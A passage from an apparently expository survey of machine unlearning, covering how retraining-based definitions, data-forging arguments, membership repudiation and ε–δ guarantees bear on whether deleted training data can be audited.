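Incomplete deletions can also look complete. If someone requests the removal of two records, a test may respond strongly after the developer removes only one. In a calculation with 16 records, Luo and colleagues required a test's response to every wrong deletion to be at most a quarter of its response to the right one. For each of the 120 pairs, at least one test met this condition when the wrong deletions involved only other records. When the wrong deletions also included removing just one of the two requested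 records, no test met it for any pair. This matters when records have copies, because a developer may easily remove some and miss others.

### Goals that retraining doesn't meet

The discussion so far has assumed that the retrained model is the right goal and that the difficulty lies in building it or comparing other models with it. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) question that goal. They distinguish between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs, and object that people often expect unlearning to achieve both.

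The deletion experiment supports this objection, since the retrained models still recited many of the deleted passages. A filter that blocks a song's lyrics would serve the songwriter better than a perfect match with a retrained model, without changing any weights. What the songwriter wants can be written as a limit:

P(lyrics | prompt) ≤ τ for every prompt

where τ is some small probability. A model can't recite too little for this purpose. Under retrain equivalence it can: if a retrained model recites the lyrics in 20% of attempts, a rate of zero misses the target by 20 points.

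For privacy, however, forgetting too much is a failure. In the earlier example, models that never saw a news article have a loss of about 3.0 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If unlearning pushes the loss to 9, anyone who tests the model can tell that the developer treated this article specially, and will probably guess that somebody asked for its removal. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues also count excessive forgetting as a detectable departure from the retrained model. A person who doesn't want anyone to know that their record was ever in the data needs the loss on it to look ordinary, so the retrained model is a sensible target.

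Yu and colleagues suggest that developers who can't use the retain set should give up retrain equivalence and measure the practical effects of unlearning instead. That would work for a songwriter, since a tester can prompt the model and count recitations. But a developer who wants to correct a test score after the questions leaked into the training data needs to know how many the model would have answered correctly without the leak. Making the model fail those questions would be easy but wouldn't provide that number, which the developer can get only from a reference model.

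## The same weights reached with and without the data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the weights can't settle whether a model learned from X, because training with X and training without it can lead to the same weights. By this argument, an auditor can't conclude that X has left no trace in an unlearned model just because the model matches a retrained one.

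Their argument starts from the fact that each training step shifts a network's weights according to the average gradient of a batch of records. Different batches can have the same average gradient. For example, a model might have a single weight w and be trained to match numbers x with a loss of ½(w − x)², which makes the gradient w − x. In this example, w is currently 1 and the learning rate is 0.5.

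| Batch | Gradients | Average | Weight after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | −1 and −7 | −4 | 3 |
| 4 and 6 | −3 and −5 | −4 | 3 |

If asked to remove the 8, the developer could leave the weight at 3 and point out that training on 4 and 6 also gives 3. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

In practice a developer would have to forge a training log, which lists the batch used at each step and the weights before and after it. An auditor repeats each step from the logged weights and accepts it if the result is within some tolerance of the next logged weights, since different hardware rounds differently. A dishonest developer keeps all the weights in the log but replaces every batch that contains X with one that doesn't and whose average gradient is nearly the same. The forged log then describes a run that never used X but produced the same model.

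Thudi and colleagues conclude that if unlearning only requires weights that training without X could have produced, a developer may be able to meet the requirement by doing nothing. They also conclude that a developer who did retrain can't prove it with a log, since a forged log would look the same. Whether a model learned from X therefore depends on how its weights were produced, and nobody can determine it from the weights. They compare training to building a Lego castle with blocks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical blocks and one wants theirs back, the builder can hand over the other friend's spare block without changing the castle.

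They also prove that large batches make forging easier. If single gradients have a total variance of σ² around their mean μ, then for a batch of b independent records

P(‖average gradient − μ‖ ≥ ε) ≤ σ² / (bε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.01 for a batch of 10,000. Nearly all such batches have about the same average gradient, so nearly any of them can replace another. In experiments with a small network that classifies handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues found replacement batches whose steps ended within about 10⁻⁶ of the originals. Even when they took all the replacements from only 1,000 images, the error stayed below 10⁻⁴.

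### How close the match has to be

Whether 10⁻⁶ is close enough depends on the auditor's tolerance. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) allows no error and gives conditions under which no other batch from the data could have produced a given training step exactly. The conditions held at every step the researchers sampled, including steps that the earlier method had classified as forgeable. Small errors also grew during training until the final models clearly differed. Baluta, who presented the work in a university talk, suggests that courts could use the test in copyright lawsuits.

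A tolerance of zero works only if the auditor has the original hardware and software. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much honest repetitions of a training step differ. For a small digit classifier, repeating a step on the same graphics card gave no error with the software's automatic speed tuning off, and an error of about 10⁻⁸ with it on. On a different card, the error was between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. An auditor with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would therefore reject an honest developer who had trained on another card.

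Forged steps usually had much larger errors than honest ones. When Suliman and colleagues replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest one, or 100 times in a number format with very coarse rounding. Replacing a single record gave errors that ranged from about the honest level to nearly 100,000 times as large. The error was smallest when the model already had a low loss on the record, because the record then hardly changed the weights. But a forger has to replace the record every time it was used in training, including early on, when the model's loss on it was still high.

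An exact match is harder still. Suliman and colleagues prove that in a fully connected network trained on one record at a time, no two different records give the same gradient. With batches of b records, they prove that infinitely many other batches give the same gradient if

d · b > h · (d + b)

where d is the number of input values per record and h the number of units in the first hidden layer. For digit images with 784 pixels, batches of 32 and eight hidden units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side 6,528, so exact matches exist. If the layer has as many units as the image has pixels, the condition never holds, though this doesn't prove that there are no matches. Even when matches exist, most aren't valid images, because their pixel values are fractions or fall outside the permitted range. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a valid one may be computationally infeasible.

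Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how rare suitable replacements are. For a given record, they consider all possible data points whose gradient is within ε of the record's. In linear regression with d > 1 inputs, and for a record with a non-zero gradient, these points make up at most a share

(d / (d − 1)) · ε / R²

of the region where the inputs lie within a distance R of the centre and the label lies between −R and R. With d = 10, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 1.1%. For small enough ε, they prove a tighter bound that shrinks like ε^d. Networks with one hidden layer have similar bounds, multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of hidden units.

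For other models, Dixit and colleagues prove that the volume of suitable points is at most

C · ε^((d − r)/2)

The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, that the data points lie in a bounded convex region, and that ε is small. It also assumes that, of the d directions in which a data point can change, at most r leave the gradient almost unchanged, where r is smaller than d. To turn the volume into a probability, the proof further assumes that the data follow a smooth density with thin tails. A randomly drawn data point is then very unlikely to be a suitable replacement.

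But the constant C grows quickly with d. With d = 100 and the smoothness constants set to 1, the bound for linear regression (r = 2) falls below the volume of the whole region only when ε is less than about 0.0005. For r = 90, ε must be less than about 10⁻²⁷, far below any rounding error that Suliman and colleagues measured. Large batches also weaken the bound, as Dixit and colleagues point out. In a batch of 1,000, one record counts for a thousandth of the average, so its replacement only needs a gradient within 0.001 of the original's to keep the step's error below 10⁻⁶.

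A forger also searches for replacements instead of drawing them at random. Dixit and colleagues accept this, but expect the resulting data to look unnatural enough for a statistical test to detect. Given this expectation and the measurements by Suliman and colleagues, a forger must choose between real records that match too loosely and constructed records that match closely but look unnatural.

None of these replies covers exact copies. A copy of X is a real record with exactly the same gradient, so the developer can log it in X's place with no error. Dixit and colleagues rule this case out by assuming a smooth density, under which two draws are never identical. But web text does contain exact copies, and one sentence occurred 61,036 times in C4. The replies therefore make forging look impractical only for records that have no copies, and the weights still don't determine the data.

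A simpler way to catch some forgers is also to compare the new model's weights with the original's. Retraining normally produces different weights, since changing even one bit can alter the outcome of training. An auditor who kept the original model should therefore be suspicious if a developer claims to have retrained without X but presents the same weights.

### Denying a membership claim

That check doesn't help when there has only ever been one model. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) consider a developer whose model was trained on some record, according to a membership test. The developer responds with a "proof of repudiation", a forged training log that leads to nearly the same model without the record. They count the proof as valid if the two models are close and membership tests give the same results on both. They report valid proofs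 for at least 98.8% of the training images of handwritten digits and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, and conclude that an accuser can't use a membership test result in court.

Suliman and colleagues' measurements weaken this conclusion, because a court's expert who applied a strict tolerance would probably reject the log. Even a perfect log would show only that the developer could have trained without the record. A court that weighs probabilities would still want to know whether the developer more likely trained with the record or without it, and it could order the developer to hand over the original files.

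The method also fails for outliers. Kong and colleagues prove this for logistic regression trained on one record at a time. If such a model has one input for each word, and only one record contains "4417", then training on that record shifts the weight for "4417" and training on any other record doesn't, so no replacement will match. Models also memorize unusual records most, so a developer is least able to deny using a record when the evidence that it was used is strongest. Kong and colleagues add that their result doesn't affect a developer's internal privacy audits, since the developer already knows what was in the data.

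### Weights, procedure and history

"This model never saw X" can mean three different things. It can mean that training without X could have produced the same weights. It can mean that the training procedure produces nearly the same distribution of models with or without X. Or it can mean that no step in the model's own training run read X.

In the one-weight model, one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose the data are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the weight starts at 1 and is trained for one step on a random pair.

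| Final weight | Pairs that lead to it | Probability with the 8 in the data | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 and 4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 2.5 | 2 and 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2 and 8, or 4 and 6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3.5 | 4 and 8 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 and 8 | 1/6 | 0 |

A final weight of 3 passes the test on weights whether the run read 2 and 8 or 4 and 6. This weight is equally likely with and without the 8 in the data, so it is no evidence of whether the 8 was there. The test on history separates the two runs, because only the first read the 8. Three of the six possible runs on the full data never read the 8. The procedure as a whole still depends on it, since a third of the runs end at weights that are impossible without the 8.

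Thudi and colleagues' argument works best against the definition by weights. They extend it to distributions by letting the developer choose how often each replacement batch comes up, so that the forged runs have the same distribution as the real ones. But someone who picks batches to imitate another run is no longer using the same training algorithm, so the argument does not refute a definition that fixes the algorithm, including how it draws batches. The developer can no longer prove compliance by showing the weights, however. Thudi and colleagues similarly say that even methods with a mathematical guarantee need a check that the developer used them.

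The definition based on history is the strictest of the three for unlearning. A model that has read X still has X in its history after a developer edits it, however well the edit works. Only retraining without X meets this definition, so developers who want to avoid retraining have to aim for the one based on the distribution.

### The definition with ε and δ

*Making AI Forget You* (2019) presents the exact version, in which unlearning and retraining must give the same distribution of models, and mentions an approximate one.

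Guo and colleagues measured closeness by probability ratios in their 2020 work on certified removal, and Sekhari and colleagues generalized the idea in 2021. The inequality with ε and δ given earlier is a simplified form of the later definition, which *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) states in full. Let A be the training algorithm and R the unlearning algorithm. For every dataset D, every set X of at most m records to delete, and every set S of possible models,

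P(R(X, A(D), T(D)) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(R(∅, A(D ∖ X), T(D ∖ X)) in S) + δ

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. T(D) is whatever information about the data the developer keeps for later deletions, and ∅ is an empty request. Suppose that ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, and that 10% of the reference models recite a poem. Then at most 0.10 × 1.65 + 0.01, or 17.5%, of the unlearned models may recite it.

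The reference on the right-hand side is a model trained without X and then run through the unlearning algorithm R with nothing to delete. This lets R add the same noise to both sides, which helps hide small differences. It also means that an R that sets every model's weights to zero satisfies the definition perfectly. Researchers therefore also ask how many records R can delete before the model's accuracy drops noticeably, and call this number the deletion capacity.

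In the one-weight example, leaving the model unchanged after a request to delete the 8 satisfies the definition only if δ is at least 1/3, the probability of ending at 3.5 or 4. If the data contain a second 8 and someone asks to delete only one, retraining without that one satisfies the definition with ε and δ both zero, even though half of the retrained models have used the other 8 in training. Leaving the model unchanged now requires a δ of only 1/6, because the remaining copy makes the two distributions more alike. Under this definition, a model can therefore keep everything it could learn from the remaining copy, and an unlearning method has less to do the closer the remaining data are to X. Removing the content itself requires including every copy in X.

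*System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) argues that the definition can be too strict. Suppose a developer trains only on a selected part C of the data and answers each deletion request by retraining on C without the deleted records. This violates the definition, because training from scratch on all the remaining data might have selected a different part. The paper proposes a definition that protects against an attacker who sees what the system still stores after the deletion, rather than one who knows everything.

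*Forget Unlearning* (2022) argues that the usual definitions are also too weak. People may decide to delete their data after seeing a published model, and their decisions can depend on other people's records. Suppose Ben withdraws his data only if the model's average prediction is above 5, and Ann's record is what pushes it above 5. If Ann later has her record deleted and the developer retrains, the absence of Ben's data still reveals that Ann's record was once included. *Forget Unlearning* concludes that in such cases retraining from scratch doesn't guarantee the deleted record's privacy, and that developers also have to protect the privacy of the records that remain.

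### What an auditor would need

To test the claim about weights, an auditor needs the weights and one way to reach them without training on X. This evidence is the easiest to produce and the least useful, since training on an exact copy of X in its place can produce the same weights.

An auditor can't tell from a single model what distribution it came from. They could compare many unlearned models with many retrained ones, as in the tests with 100 of each, but only for models that take little compute to train. The alternative is a mathematical proof that the algorithm has the property, and evidence that the developer ran that algorithm. For differentially private training, the evidence must also cover the random noise, because the guarantee doesn't hold without it.

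Checking the claim about history requires a log of the training run, and checking the whole log takes about as much computation as training. Checking a sample of the steps takes less computation but can easily miss a single record. If training went through the data three times, it used the record in three steps, and an auditor who repeats a random 1% of all steps has only about a 3% chance of including any of them. The log also has to begin with random weights, because a log that begins with a pretrained model doesn't show what data that model had already been trained on.

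Engineers can reduce rounding error. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) addresses how to make training repeatable across different hardware, so that clients can check a company that trains models for them. As the error between honest repetitions shrinks, an auditor can set a smaller tolerance, which leaves a forger less room.

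With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince an auditor that a run followed given rules without revealing the data or the weights, and the auditor doesn't have to repeat the run. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning and includes protection against forging. Its definition of forging covers replacing a batch with a smaller or larger one, as well as one of equal size.

Thudi and colleagues suggested using verified computation, but they also recognized its limits. The proof it produces shows which data a computation used. A developer could still train on X, find replacement records that have the same effect, and then run a verified computation on those. To rule this out, an auditor would also have to know where each record came from and what the developer knew when choosing it.
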